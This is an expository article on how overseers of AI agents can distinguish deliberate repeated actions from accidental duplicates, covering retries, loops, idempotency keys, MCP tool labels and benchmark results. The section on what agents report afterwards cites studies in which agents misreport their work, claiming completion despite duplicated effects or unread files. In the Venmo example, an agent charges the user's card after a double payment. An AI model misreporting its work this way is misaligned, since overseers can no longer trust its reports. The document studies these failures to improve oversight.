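# Telling deliberate repeated actions from accidental ones when overseeing AI agents

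## What it means for a repeated action to be intended

An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its core, that carries out a task by acting on other systems, such as by placing orders, sending emails, moving money or editing databases. A step that changes something outside the agent is an external action, or a write. A repeat is a later external action that matches an earlier one in kind and in most of its content, such as a second payment of the same sum to the same person. Some repeats are what the user asked for. Others leave a duplicate effect, which is a second real-world effect where the user wanted only one, such as an extra payment that someone then has to recover.

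An agent's overseer is the person or program that watches the agent and can allow, block or query its actions. The overseer usually sees the actions but has to guess at the reasons for them. Shops, banks, hospitals and stock exchanges have long had the same difficulty when they received two identical orders and had to decide what to do with the second. With an agent, though, a model composes each order from scratch, and the second may or may not reflect anything that deserves to be called a decision.

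### One log, four histories

Suppose an office manager has an agent that restocks supplies. At 10:02 the agent orders one toner cartridge from a supplier for delivery to the third floor, and at 10:04 it places the same order again. Its log contains these two calls but not the replies to them. At least four different sequences of events could have produced this log.

In one case, the supplier's reply to the 10:02 order never arrived, so the agent timed out and tried again. This retry (a further attempt after the first failed or had an unknown outcome) makes sense if the supplier never received the first order, but buys a surplus cartridge if it did. Li (2026) points out in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that a timeout looks the same to the agent whether the service never executed the request, executed it but lost the reply, or has yet to execute it.

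An agent can also repeat an action because it is stuck in a loop. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server, received a pair of coordinates, and failed to mark that server as visited, so the same search returned the same coordinates twice more. Similarly, if the office agent fails to tick toner off its shopping list, toner will still be on the list at 10:04, and the agent could order it again. *DeLoop* counts a repeated call as a loop only if it returns the same observation. A second toner order would probably return a new order number, so the paper's detector would miss it, even though the agent had gone wrong in much the same way.

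The agent may also have crashed at 10:03. Many agents run inside a framework, software that saves their progress so that an interrupted run can continue. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five frameworks and found that one, CrewAI, reran finished steps after a restore and repeated their effects, contrary to its documentation. Careful record-keeping reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a crash can happen after the supplier accepts the order but before the framework records it. According to *Nexus* (2026), a journal of the agent's steps cannot show whether an operation missing from it took effect.

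Finally, the manager may have wanted two cartridges, and the agent may have ordered them one at a time. *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs*, by Malcolm Featonby, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), discusses a similar case (announced in AWS's *New Amazon Builders' Library Article*, 2021; copied by a reader into the web-annotation service Hypothesis, 2021). Amazon found that treating identical requests from one customer as a single request does not always work. Two identical requests, moments apart, to create a database table are probably one request that arrived twice, but a customer who sends two identical requests for a virtual server may well want two servers.

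Repeating a call does not always repeat its effect. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) describes an experiment in AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps where researchers test agents. The experimenters repeated the last write of each correct run and compared only the number of writes that took effect. In 11 of 16 task templates, the repeat did not change that number. In others it did. One repeat queued the same song twice, and another created an extra payment request. An overseer who counts every repeated line in a log as a duplicate effect will raise many false alarms.

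### Three senses of "intended"

Two people who knew everything about the 10:04 order could still disagree over whether it was intended, because "intended" could mean that the agent meant to make the call, that the agent meant to cause a second effect, or that the user wanted a second effect. Which of these are true varies from one history to the next.

| History | Agent meant to make the call | Agent meant to cause a second effect | User wanted a second effect |
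|---|---|---|---|
| Retry after a lost reply | Yes | No | No |
| Loop | Yes, in a thin sense | No | No |
| Restart | No, if the framework re-ran the step | No | No |
| User who wanted two | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The retry is the case most likely to mislead an overseer. The agent chose to send the 10:04 order, and may even have written in its reasoning that the first order timed out and should be placed again, so an overseer who looks for signs of deliberation will find them. But the agent was trying to get the one cartridge the manager wanted, so the duplicate was an accident even though the call was deliberate. In a restart, the model may not have chosen anything, because the framework ran a stored step again. In the loop, the model did produce the call, but the "yes" is weak because the model apparently took no account of having made the call before.

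An agent can also intend a repeated effect that the user does not want. If told to buy "toner for the third-floor printers", it might order a cartridge for each of two printers when the manager wanted one for them to share. The agent would have meant both to make the call and to cause the second effect. In another case, a restart could cause an agent to accidentally order a second cartridge that the manager was about to ask for.

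Whether a repeated toner order is deliberate depends on what the manager wanted, because the manager pays for the toner. A repeat is deliberate if the user wanted its second effect and accidental if not, whether or not the agent chose to make the call. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) uses a similar criterion. It studies what agents do after their code fails halfway through a task, and it labels an action harmful if it caused a change that the task statement did not allow. Applying that label does not require working out what the agent was trying to do. The agent's intention is still useful to an overseer as evidence of what the user wanted. If an agent has understood its instructions and means to place two toner orders, the user probably asked for two.

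### A counterfactual test

We can distinguish many accidental repeats from deliberate ones by asking whether the agent would have acted again if it had known the true outcome of its first action. If the office agent learned at 10:03 that the supplier had accepted its order, it would have no reason to retry after a lost reply, but it would still place the second order if the manager had asked for two cartridges.

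*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) reports two runs that come close to this test. In both, Claude Sonnet 5 was asked to send $200 to each of eight coworkers through Venmo. The first payment, to Alex, went through, but the agent received a server error that did not reveal this. In one run, the agent looked up its payments to Alex, found the $200, and moved on to the other seven coworkers. In the other, it started the payments again without looking, and Alex got $400. The extra payment emptied the Venmo balance, so the agent charged the last coworker's $200 to the user's card. Both runs passed all eleven of the task's automatic checks. With only two runs, and with the agent itself choosing whether to look, this is an illustration rather than a controlled experiment. Still, the second payment to Alex seems unintended, because the same model did not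 pay Alex again when it knew the first payment had gone through.

The test is harder to apply to loops. Chen and colleagues found agents repeating calls that were still recorded verbatim in the model's context. "Known" therefore has to mean that the outcome affected the agent's choice, not just that the information was available. A confirmation in the context is weak evidence that the agent intended a later repeat.

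The test closely resembles a formal account of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024). Whether AI systems have intentions at all is contentious, and the paper tries to avoid the dispute with a definition that can be checked against behaviour. In its simplest version, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it also guaranteed to cause the outcome. Alice waters her plants, and they grow. She would not have bothered if they had been certain to grow anyway, so she intended the growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still have burned down the garage if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction was a side effect.

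The surplus cartridge is in the position of Alice's car, and a little arithmetic makes this exact. Ward and colleagues refine their definition to allow that an agent may intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others, which is just what a retry requires. Say the agent puts even odds on the 10:02 order having failed. It values having a cartridge at 1 and sets the nuisance of a surplus one at 0.4, so that two cartridges are worth 0.6. Its options then come out as follows:

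- Ordering again is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.
- Stopping is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

So the agent orders again. Suppose that, if the first order failed, a cartridge would arrive even if the agent stopped. Stopping would then be worth 1, and the agent would no longer have a reason to order again. So it intended its second order to provide a cartridge in case the first had failed. Suppose instead that, if the first order succeeded, a surplus cartridge would arrive even if the agent stopped. Stopping would then be worth only 0.3, and the agent would still order again. Getting a surplus cartridge was therefore not part of its reason for ordering again, although it knew that the second order had an even chance of causing one.

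Nobody can read these values directly from a real system, so Ward and colleagues fix an outcome and watch whether the behaviour changes. For a language model, fixing an outcome means mentioning it in the prompt. They instructed GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user's question already mentioned a banana, but still hinted when the question mentioned an apple.

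The method has a weakness that would also affect any overseer who used it. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Naively, this implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have led the model to recognize what the text was, or to become more cautious and less helpful. Telling an agent something can change more than its knowledge of one fact. An agent instructed to buy two cartridges might take the remark "your first order went through" as a hint to stop.

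Even a perfect version of the test would not show whether the user wanted the repeated action. The agent that misread "the third-floor printers" would order the second cartridge knowing it had already ordered the first, and the manager would still have one too many. A blind retry, on the other hand, might supply a second cartridge that the manager did want. Under the test, that order would count as the agent's mistake, but blocking it would wrongly leave the manager one cartridge short.

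### Watching an agent and being told

*A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999) defines plan recognition as inferring an agent's goals from observations of its actions. Many plan recognition programs rely on a plan library, a list of the known ways to break each goal into steps. In the paper's example, a space station operator opens an access panel and starts a generator, which could be steps towards more electrical power or more oxygen. Power becomes the likelier goal if time passes and the operator never starts the oxygen unit, while oxygen becomes likelier if the oxygen level had just dropped. Context helps in the toner example too, where a timeout at 10:03 suggests a retry and a second printer on the third floor suggests that two were wanted.

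How well this works depends on what the recogniser assumes about mistakes. Albrecht and Stone (2018) note in their survey of the field, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, that some methods assume an agent will always choose the same action after the same history. That makes the modelling easier, but it leaves no room for an agent that errs. Because such a recogniser must assign a purpose to every action, it would probably interpret a second toner order as an attempt to get a second cartridge, even if the agent placed the order by mistake.

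Goldman and colleagues also describe a distinction from Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1981). In keyhole recognition, the recogniser only watches the agent. In intended recognition, the agent cooperates by acting so that the recogniser will understand it. "Intended" here refers to the recognition, not to whether a repeat was deliberate. An overseer with only the log is doing keyhole recognition, since the agent addressed its orders to the supplier, not the overseer. If the agent attached the note "second of two, for the copy room" to the 10:04 order, the overseer would be doing intended recognition. Featonby's remedy at Amazon is broadly similar, in that the customer puts its own identifier, generally known as an idempotency key, on each request, and the service treats requests with the same identifier as one.

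A note from the agent is only as reliable as the agent's understanding of what it has done, which can be poor. In Li's experiments, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an effect. A cooperative agent that has misread its instructions will also label the unwanted cartridge "second of two" in good faith.

### The overseer's two errors

An overseer judging a repeated action can wrongly allow an accidental duplicate or block a repeat that the user wanted. Payment companies have used automatic overseers of this kind for years. According to *Error 11 A duplicate transaction has been submitted* (2025), the payment gateway Authorize.net compares each charge with those of the previous few minutes on fields such as card number, amount and invoice number, and returns an error when they match. This protects a shopper who accidentally clicks "pay" twice.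 But the check has no information about what the shopper wants, so it also blocks someone who comes back a minute later to buy a second identical item, if the shop sends the same details again.

Making such a rule stricter usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Trofimov and Novikov worked out what would have happened if a program had matched their agents' calls by content. It would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly it compared the calls. In 30 episodes, it would also have matched writes that the task required. For instance, an agent that had emptied a shopping cart needed to add the same product again before it could place the next order.

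For this reason, a count of duplicates alone is a bad score for an overseer or an agent. *RetryBench* (2026) points out that, for retries, such a count rewards a model that never resolves a failed call, even when it could safely try again. In Lia and Dipta's payment task, an agent that stopped at the first error would never have paid Alex twice, but if the payment had actually failed, it would not have paid Alex at all. Whether a duplicate or a missed action is worse depends on what is at stake. An extra toner cartridge can be stored until someone needs it, but the user has to ask Alex to return an extra $200. Asking the user can avoid both mistakes, but it interrupts them each time.

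## Writes that time out: what can be known about the first attempt

When the office agent's 10:02 order times out, the supplier may never have received it, may have accepted it and sent a confirmation that got lost, or may still have it in a queue. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases.

Li calls such states observation-equivalent. The response the agent sees is equally likely in all of them, and any query the agent sends before the effect becomes visible gets the same answer in each. An overseer reading the log usually can't tell the states apart either.

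Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, classify a call from the caller's view as confirmed, failed or unknown, and note that "unknown" describes the caller's knowledge, not what happened. Each way of acting on an unknown outcome can go wrong. Retrying can duplicate the effect, carrying on as if the call had worked can leave a required effect missing, and issuing a refund can reverse a payment that never happened. An overseer who blocks the 10:04 order also takes a risk, because the 10:02 order may not have gone through.

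### Why checking is not enough

The usual precaution is a read-back, a query to the outside service to see whether an earlier action took effect. The office agent would look through the supplier's list of recent orders and order again only if the first order was missing. This works if the supplier's confirmation got lost but fails if the first order is still in progress. Li proves that no way of checking can succeed in every case.

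The proof compares two cases. In the first, the supplier never executes the 10:02 order. In the second, the supplier executes it late, at 10:20, and the supplier's order list runs three minutes behind. Suppose a recovery policy depends only on what the agent observes and, in the first case, always gets the manager a cartridge within ten minutes. To do that, it must order again by 10:12. Every query returns the same result in both cases until 10:23, so the agent also orders again by 10:12 in the second case. The original order then goes through at 10:20, and the manager has two cartridges.

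More generally, if the policy finishes within time T and the service's records lag by λ, any delay longer than T + λ produces a duplicate. A policy that waits longer has a larger T and so tolerates longer delays, but a long enough delay will always produce a duplicate.

The argument does not cover a policy that sometimes gives up, or one that can ask someone who knows what is in the queue. It also doesn't apply if the service guarantees a maximum delay, Δ, because the agent can then wait Δ + λ after the timeout, check once, and trust the result. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

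Checking is still worth doing. Suppose that of 100 orders that timed out, 50 never reached the supplier, 40 went through but lost their confirmations, and 10 are still in the queue. An agent that reorders all 100 without checking causes 50 duplicates. An agent that first checks an up-to-date order list finds the 40 and reorders only the other 60, causing 10 duplicates. In practice, the number of remaining duplicates depends on how often requests are delayed, which neither the agent nor the overseer normally knows.

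### Why a key is enough

With an idempotency key, the agent doesn't need to know whether its first attempt succeeded. It attaches a key to its order and resends the order with the same key until the supplier confirms. This assumes that the supplier executes each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. Every copy carries the same key, including the one in the queue and any that the network delivers twice, so at most one can take effect. Once the supplier confirms, the agent knows that the order took effect exactly once. For an order with several parts, Li's proof also requires that an interrupted batch resume where it stopped.

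The proof is short because it relies on the service to merge duplicate requests. If the supplier ignores keys, attaching one has no effect. The agent must also attach the key to its first attempt, because the service can't use a key to match a retry to a request that was sent without one. Keys also expire. The service described in *RetryBench* keeps them for 24 hours and merges requests only if their contents match. If an agent resumed the toner order two days later, even the right key would not prevent a duplicate order.

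### What nine models did

Li built a simulated workplace called LIMBO to see how agents handle these cases. Its six services cover social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Across 25,930 episodes, nine models from five companies carried out tasks such as billing several customers and then emailing the finance team. LIMBO injected twelve kinds of fault at the point where a request meets a service, and it recorded every real effect in a ledger that the agents could not see. The grader counted duplicates from the ledger, including any that the agent later reversed, such as a double charge that was refunded. Each task's instructions ended by asking for every action to happen exactly once, so a second effect was clearly unwanted.

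As Li intended, the agents could not tell whether a write had gone through before the timeout. The agent's next action matched 87% of the time between episodes that differed only in this respect, and 82% of the time between two runs of the same episode.

The table shows the percentage of episodes with a duplicate, for faults where the original request took effect. The last two columns cover four of the models. The first of these columns is for the ordinary services, where only billing and one social network accepted keys, and the second is for a variant where every write accepted them.

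| What happened to the request | Six stronger models | Two weaker models | Four models, ordinary services | Same four, keys accepted everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed, reply lost | 0.5 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Executed, but the service returned a server error | 8 | 47 | 21 | 6 |
| Still in progress at the timeout | 56 | 70–71 | 61 | 9 |
| Delivered twice, with a normal success reply | 74 | 75 | 74 | 7 |

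When only the reply was lost, the stronger models nearly always checked before acting, and the check gave the right answer. The same check misled them when the request was still in progress. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to announce a software release on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, did not find the announcement, and posted it again. The first post then appeared, 90 simulated seconds after the agent had sent it, and the agent reported the task as completed.

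All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a delayed request still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them had read that the service's records lagged by a few minutes, and they waited that long after the error. But the lag starts only when the service has executed the request, and the agents could not know when that would be.

Agents duplicated writes more often when they could check misleading records than when they had no records to check. Among the stronger models, writes without key support led to duplicates in 28% of episodes when the agent could consult up-to-date records, 31% when the records lagged, and 13% for the one service with no records. Without records, agents usually asked a simulated human operator, who could see what had really happened.

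All the models did about equally badly when the network delivered a request twice. The agent received an ordinary success message, so it had no reason to look for a problem. An overseer would have had no reason either, since the agent's log would contain only one call.

LIMBO also included a condition in which the software beneath the model automatically retried any request that timed out, as many standard client libraries do. The share of episodes in which every required effect happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The software created the duplicate before the model saw any result. When an overseer finds a repeated action, the software may therefore have repeated it without any decision by the model.

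Li then removed the closing sentence about acting exactly once. On faults that a check could resolve, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% of episodes, mostly because of the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%. Duplicates rose from 58% to 71% on delayed requests and hardly changed on requests delivered twice. Most people who order toner do not add such a sentence, so the table probably understates how often agents cause duplicates after a fault. But these rates cover only episodes in which a fault occurred, and the services were simulated, so they are a poor guide to how often an office agent would cause a duplicate in an ordinary week.

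### Waiting compared with keys

Checking would be reliable if the delay had a known limit, so Li tested an agent with software that waited before checking. When every delayed request went through after 90 seconds, waiting 60 seconds gave exactly one effect in 43% of episodes, and waiting 120 seconds did so in 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting five minutes gave exactly one effect in 67% of episodes. Waiting an hour raised that to 84%, but the average episode then took about 50 simulated minutes. When every write accepted a key, agents reached 92% in about one minute, without any software to make them use the keys. The figures depend on the range of delays Li chose, but any fixed wait will fail for delays that exceed it.

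The remaining failures with keys came from how the agents used them. In 432 cases, an agent resent a delayed request under its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those produced a duplicate. In two cases, an agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. Software that assigned the keys itself would have prevented these duplicates. It would also prevent them when agents rewrite their code after a crash and choose new identifiers.

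Protective software can also change how an agent behaves. One of Li's wrappers checked for an earlier effect before letting a repeat through, and told the agent about this check. In response, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help in 3% of delayed-request episodes instead of 12%. The wrapper could not detect requests in progress any better than the agent could, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. Telling an agent to expect more checking than an overseer can do may be worse than telling it nothing.

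### When a retry is justified

An agent can retry without good reason and be lucky. If the supplier never received the 10:02 order, even a careless second order leaves the manager with exactly one cartridge. *RetryBench* therefore judges the decision to retry separately from what happened next. Under its rule, a retry is justified if at least one of two conditions holds:

- The retry carries a key that the service has promised to honour for this same operation, with the same content, and the key has not expired.
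- In every state of the world consistent with the evidence, the first attempt has ended, has had no effect, and cannot have one later.

The second condition is hard to meet. If an agent checks after a timeout and finds no record of the write, the records may be out of date. The first attempt may have failed for good, may still be in progress, or may have succeeded without showing up yet. An unprotected retry causes a duplicate in the last two cases, so the rule forbids it. Doing nothing leaves the task undone in the first case. Retrying with the original key makes the write take effect exactly once in all three.

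The benchmark uses this situation to test whether models pick the safe option when they have it. Three versions of GPT-5.6 received the original key and a full explanation of the rules. Some prompts also showed a second key that belonged to no earlier request and so protected nothing. Two of the models, Sol and Terra, reused the original key in all 40 decisions under every wording. The third, Luna, did so in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". In the other 30, Luna retried with the second key 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times. The gap was similar when both descriptions were rephrased, with Luna reusing the original key in 113 of 120 decisions under the first description and 27 of 120 under the second.

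This result comes from one model on four invented software tasks, and the phrase "recovery key" encourages its use. But the facts about the first attempt were identical in both versions, so an overseer who treated Luna's choice as a considered judgement about whether that attempt had failed would have mistaken a response to the label for a judgement. The order of the options also affected retries in a separate test whose prompt said little about how reliable the check was. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list.

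### What checks and keys each leave unsolved

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests a wrapper that checks, on the agent's behalf, whether the intended result is in place after an ambiguous failure. The check returns true, false or unknown, and the wrapper resends the request, with a key, only if the answer is false. Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, performed two tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest rate of faults, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the account task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task.

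The comparison favors the wrapper because the instructions for the unprotected agent told it to retry without checking and to leave out keys. A separate run showed that the improvement came from checking. An agent that checked but never retried completed about 80% of its tasks and caused duplicates in 20%. The full wrapper, which could also retry, completed about 72% and caused duplicates in 28%. The run was small, so the difference may be noise, but there was no sign that adding retries helped.

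A check also depends on how it defines success. The invoice task could leave a database record with only some of its fields filled in, and a check that looked only for the record would have accepted it. Somebody has to write down what counts as a complete result for each kind of action. For the toner order, an overseer would need to know whether "order received" on the supplier's page means that a cartridge will be sent.

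The wrapper's keys can block repeats that users want. Mansoor and colleagues compute each key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time slot, so two identical toner orders in the same slot would get the same key. A supplier that honoured keys would discard the second order even if the manager had asked for two. A retry that fell just into the next slot would get a new key, which would not protect against a duplicate order. Because a key computed from a request's content doesn't show how many effects the user wants, somebody who knows the number has to assign one key to each wanted effect.

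Even a key that works perfectly can leave a system unable to tell whether its first attempt took effect. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tests a system that records each action before sending it, attaches a key that the target honours, and queries the target after a crash to find out what happened. In 200 crashes and replays, the full system never repeated an effect, while each of three simpler systems repeated effects 117 times. With only the query turned off, there were still no duplicates, but the system could not tell whether the action had happened in any of the 100 trials where the crash came after the effect and before the system had recorded it. With the query turned on, no trials were left unresolved in this way. The trials all reuse 24 constructed cases, so they are less independent than the counts suggest, but the difference is hardly in doubt.

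The key guarantees that the supplier will not send two cartridges for one order, but the office manager cannot tell from it whether to expect any. It also does not help if the agent gives up on the supplier and orders from another one, which has no record of the key. Resolving the uncertainty has drawbacks too. Xu's full system handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as finished without saved evidence, so when Xu made the saving of evidence fail, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved.

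Some actions include a condition that prevents them from taking effect twice. One of Xu's operations changed a case's status only if the case still had the old one. When a reply was lost and the request was repeated, even the simplest systems did not apply the change again, because the case no longer met the condition. A toner order placed on the condition that none is already on its way would work similarly, provided the supplier checked the condition itself.

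### What a tool's label says about repetition

Agents increasingly reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for describing and calling tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four optional labels that a tool can carry, which cover whether it only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is idempotent, and whether it deals with outside parties. The idempotent label appears to be what an overseer needs, because it means that a caller can safely repeat the call with the same arguments. The guidance suggests treating such a tool as safe to retry after a failure.

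All four labels are hints, however, and the standard does not enforce them. It specifies that clients should not trust them unless they come from a trusted server. By default, a tool with no label counts as unsafe to repeat, but clients vary in how strictly they apply this rule.

Li (2026) found in *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* that a label can also be accurate and still mislead. Suppose the office agent sets the stock level for toner to 10, gets a timeout, and tries again successfully. The agent then changes the level to 20 at the manager's request. If the first request was only delayed, it can now go through and set the level back to 10. The tool's label is accurate, because setting a level to 10 twice is harmless on its own, but the late request has overwritten a newer change. A service that kept track of keys would have recognised the late request as one it had already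 carried out, and ignored it.

Li reproduced this with real tools. A reference tool for writing files is labeled idempotent, but it first empties the file and then fills it. Li paused one attempt between these steps, let a retry write "AO", and let a later operation write "B-EXPANDED". When the paused attempt resumed, the file read "AOEXPANDED", which nobody had asked for. In another test, after the retry reported success, the stalled first attempt briefly emptied the file before filling it again. This happened in all three runs that did not wait for the first attempt to finish, and checking only the final contents would have missed it.

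Waiting for the first attempt is sometimes impossible, because its reply may never come. Li compared three rules for this case, with nine runs each. Always going ahead completed all nine runs but left the wrong result in three. Always waiting for the missing reply completed none. The third rule, going ahead only if a late first attempt could not harm what followed, completed six, all correctly, and left three unresolved. To apply the third rule, Li had to describe by hand what each tool does, which is far more information than any of the labels contain.

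The labels are also sparse on the tools where they would matter. Trofimov and Novikov collected them from 98,291 tools on public servers in July 2026. About 74% of the tools had at least one label, but a single publisher accounted for 45% of all the tools and had filled in all four labels on every one. Among the rest, 47% had no labels. The most common combination overall described a tool that only reads data, is not destructive, is idempotent and deals with outside parties. An overseer gains little from learning that such a tool is safe to repeat, since reading data twice doesn't place a duplicate order.

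Trofimov and Novikov did not call the tools, so some may handle repeats better than their labels suggest. But the labels cannot show what would settle whether a repeat is safe, such as whether the tool accepts idempotency keys or where a caller can look up the outcome of an earlier request. A tool's description or list of inputs can include this information, but each client then has to learn it tool by tool.

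According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the protocol's July 2026 revision removed the means of resuming a broken response. A client that loses the connection must send the request again as a new one, with a new request number. A server that used this number as a key would therefore treat the retry as a new request. An optional extension lets a server return a reference that the client can use to check progress. This helps with slow operations, but the reply containing the reference can also get lost, as Trofimov and Novikov observed of an earlier version.

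### What agents report afterwards

In LIMBO, an overseer who could not see the supplier's records would have found the agent's own account almost useless for detecting duplicates. Agents reported completion in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, and in 80% they also left blank the space for listing operations whose outcome was uncertain.

Other studies have found that agents often report work they have not done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files that fitted easily in their context windows. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The agents were under no pressure to mislead, and their own records contained the evidence that contradicted them. *Characterizing and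 Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the false claims it identified in coding agents' reports overstated what the work had achieved. One agent announced that all tasks were complete after two tests passed, although its code skipped a required step in some cases.

False reports of success can lead an overseer to block a needed retry. If the agent says the toner is on order when the 10:02 request failed, the 10:04 order looks like a duplicate. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured such reports in simulated customer service. When agents failed at a task, they claimed success 45% of the time in airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the device and contradict the agent, which probably explains much of the difference, although a single domain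 is not enough to prove it.

Having a second model read the log is a poor substitute for checking the outcome directly. Advani asked five models to judge from the record whether an agent had succeeded, using several kinds of prompt. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages, which an agent also produces when it has wrongly judged the task finished. Simple statistical classifiers based on word and phrase counts scored 0.83 on tasks they had not seen. That is good enough to pick out runs for a person to inspect, but not to establish whether the supplier has an order.

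### What an outcome signal tells an overseer

A confirmed success rules out a sensible retry if it came before the repeat. If the supplier had answered the 10:02 order with an order number before the agent ordered again at 10:04, either somebody wanted a second cartridge or the agent made some other mistake, and the overseer has to check the manager's instructions to find out which. The confirmation must concern the effect itself. In one of Li's tests, a browser tool reported a successful click five seconds before the web page saved anything, so the reported "success" showed only that the agent had pressed the button. A confirmation also doesn't prove that there was only one effect, since LIMBO delivered some requests twice.

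Proof that the first attempt failed is more useful still, because the overseer then doesn't need to know whether the repeat was deliberate. If the supplier rejected the 10:02 order because of a missing postcode, the corrected order will produce the only cartridge, and the overseer can let it through. In LIMBO, faults in which the service clearly refused the request led to duplicates in 0.4% of episodes. The proof must also show that the first attempt cannot still succeed. An empty order list shows this only if the supplier guarantees that the list is current and that nothing is waiting in the queue.

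A timeout, a dropped connection, a general server error or an empty result from records that may lag leaves the outcome of the first attempt unknown. The agent's decision to try again does not change this, and neither does its closing report or an "idempotent" label on the tool. The overseer often knows that the user wants one cartridge but not whether the supplier accepted the first order, and it cannot learn that by studying the agent's reasoning. If the first order carried a key that the supplier honours, the overseer can let the agent resend it under the same key. If the supplier publishes a maximum delay, the overseer can hold the second order until that time has passed and then check. Otherwise it should hold the order and ask someone who can see the supplier's side, or let the manager choose between the risk of two cartridges and the risk of none.

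## Code that fails halfway: how well matching calls identify unwanted repeats

An agent can also repeat a write when no reply has gone missing. Many agents act by writing short programs, and a program can fail partway through. Suppose the office agent writes a block that adds a toner cartridge to the supplier's shopping cart, saves the third-floor address and places the order, but the last line has a bug. The block stops there, with the cartridge already in the cart and the address saved. The agent sees an error message, rewrites the block, and runs it again from the top.

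In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov measured what such reruns do in AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps. The failures came from ordinary bugs in the agents' own code rather than being injected. The apps' records usually show which writes succeeded before the block failed, so an overseer has more information than it would after a timeout. It still has to judge whether the repeated writes are wanted, and the study tests how well it can do this by comparing calls.

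### Replaying the failures

The study draws on 13,988 recorded runs from AppWorld's official experiments and its leaderboard. In total, 1,897 code blocks failed after at least one write, and the agent issued the same writes again in 70.6% of those cases. A slightly better search raised the number of episodes to 1,917. Trofimov and Novikov randomly sampled 100 episodes with models released before 2025 and 100 with later models.

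AppWorld can replay a run exactly, so the researchers re-executed each episode from its recorded code and saved the databases at three points: before the failed block (A), after it (B), and at the end of the run (C). Comparing A with B showed that the failed block had changed something in 145 of the 200 episodes. In 51 others, the saved databases contained no trace of the write, often because they included only part of some apps' data. In the remaining four, saving the databases failed.

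The difference between B and C shows what the agent did next. Two language models independently compared this difference with the task statement, with the identity of the model that had produced the run withheld. They labelled an action harmful if it made a change the task did not allow. Buying the wrong product counted as harmful, while only putting it in the cart did not.

In 169 of 200 episodes, the two annotators agreed on whether there was a harmful action. The researchers settled the rest using the database. One researcher also labelled 60 episodes without seeing the annotators' answers and matched them on 59. This is reassuring, but the annotators had agreed on all 60, so these were presumably easier episodes. Identifying harm from the database was also difficult. The first version of the comparison skipped large tables, so every cart appeared unchanged.

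### How often the reruns did harm

Harm followed in 30 (21%) of the 143 confirmed episodes whose outcome the researchers could determine, and in all 30 the damage was still there when the run ended. The raw share underweights the older models, which produced far more of the failures but had a sample of the same size as the newer models. Each sampled episode from an older model represents about 14 in the full set, and each from a newer model about 5. Harm followed in 18 of 61 older-model episodes and 12 of 82 newer-model episodes, so the weighted share is (18 × 14.03 + 12 × 5.14) / (61 × 14.03 + 82 × 5.14), or 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%).

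Trofimov and Novikov distinguish three kinds of harm. Duplication means the agent applies an effect again. Destruction means it removes something that existed before the block and was unrelated to the task. A wrong change is a new write the task did not require. The table counts each harmful episode once.

| Model | Confirmed episodes | Harmful | Duplication | Destruction | Wrong change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
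| GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B | 56 | 17 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Others | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

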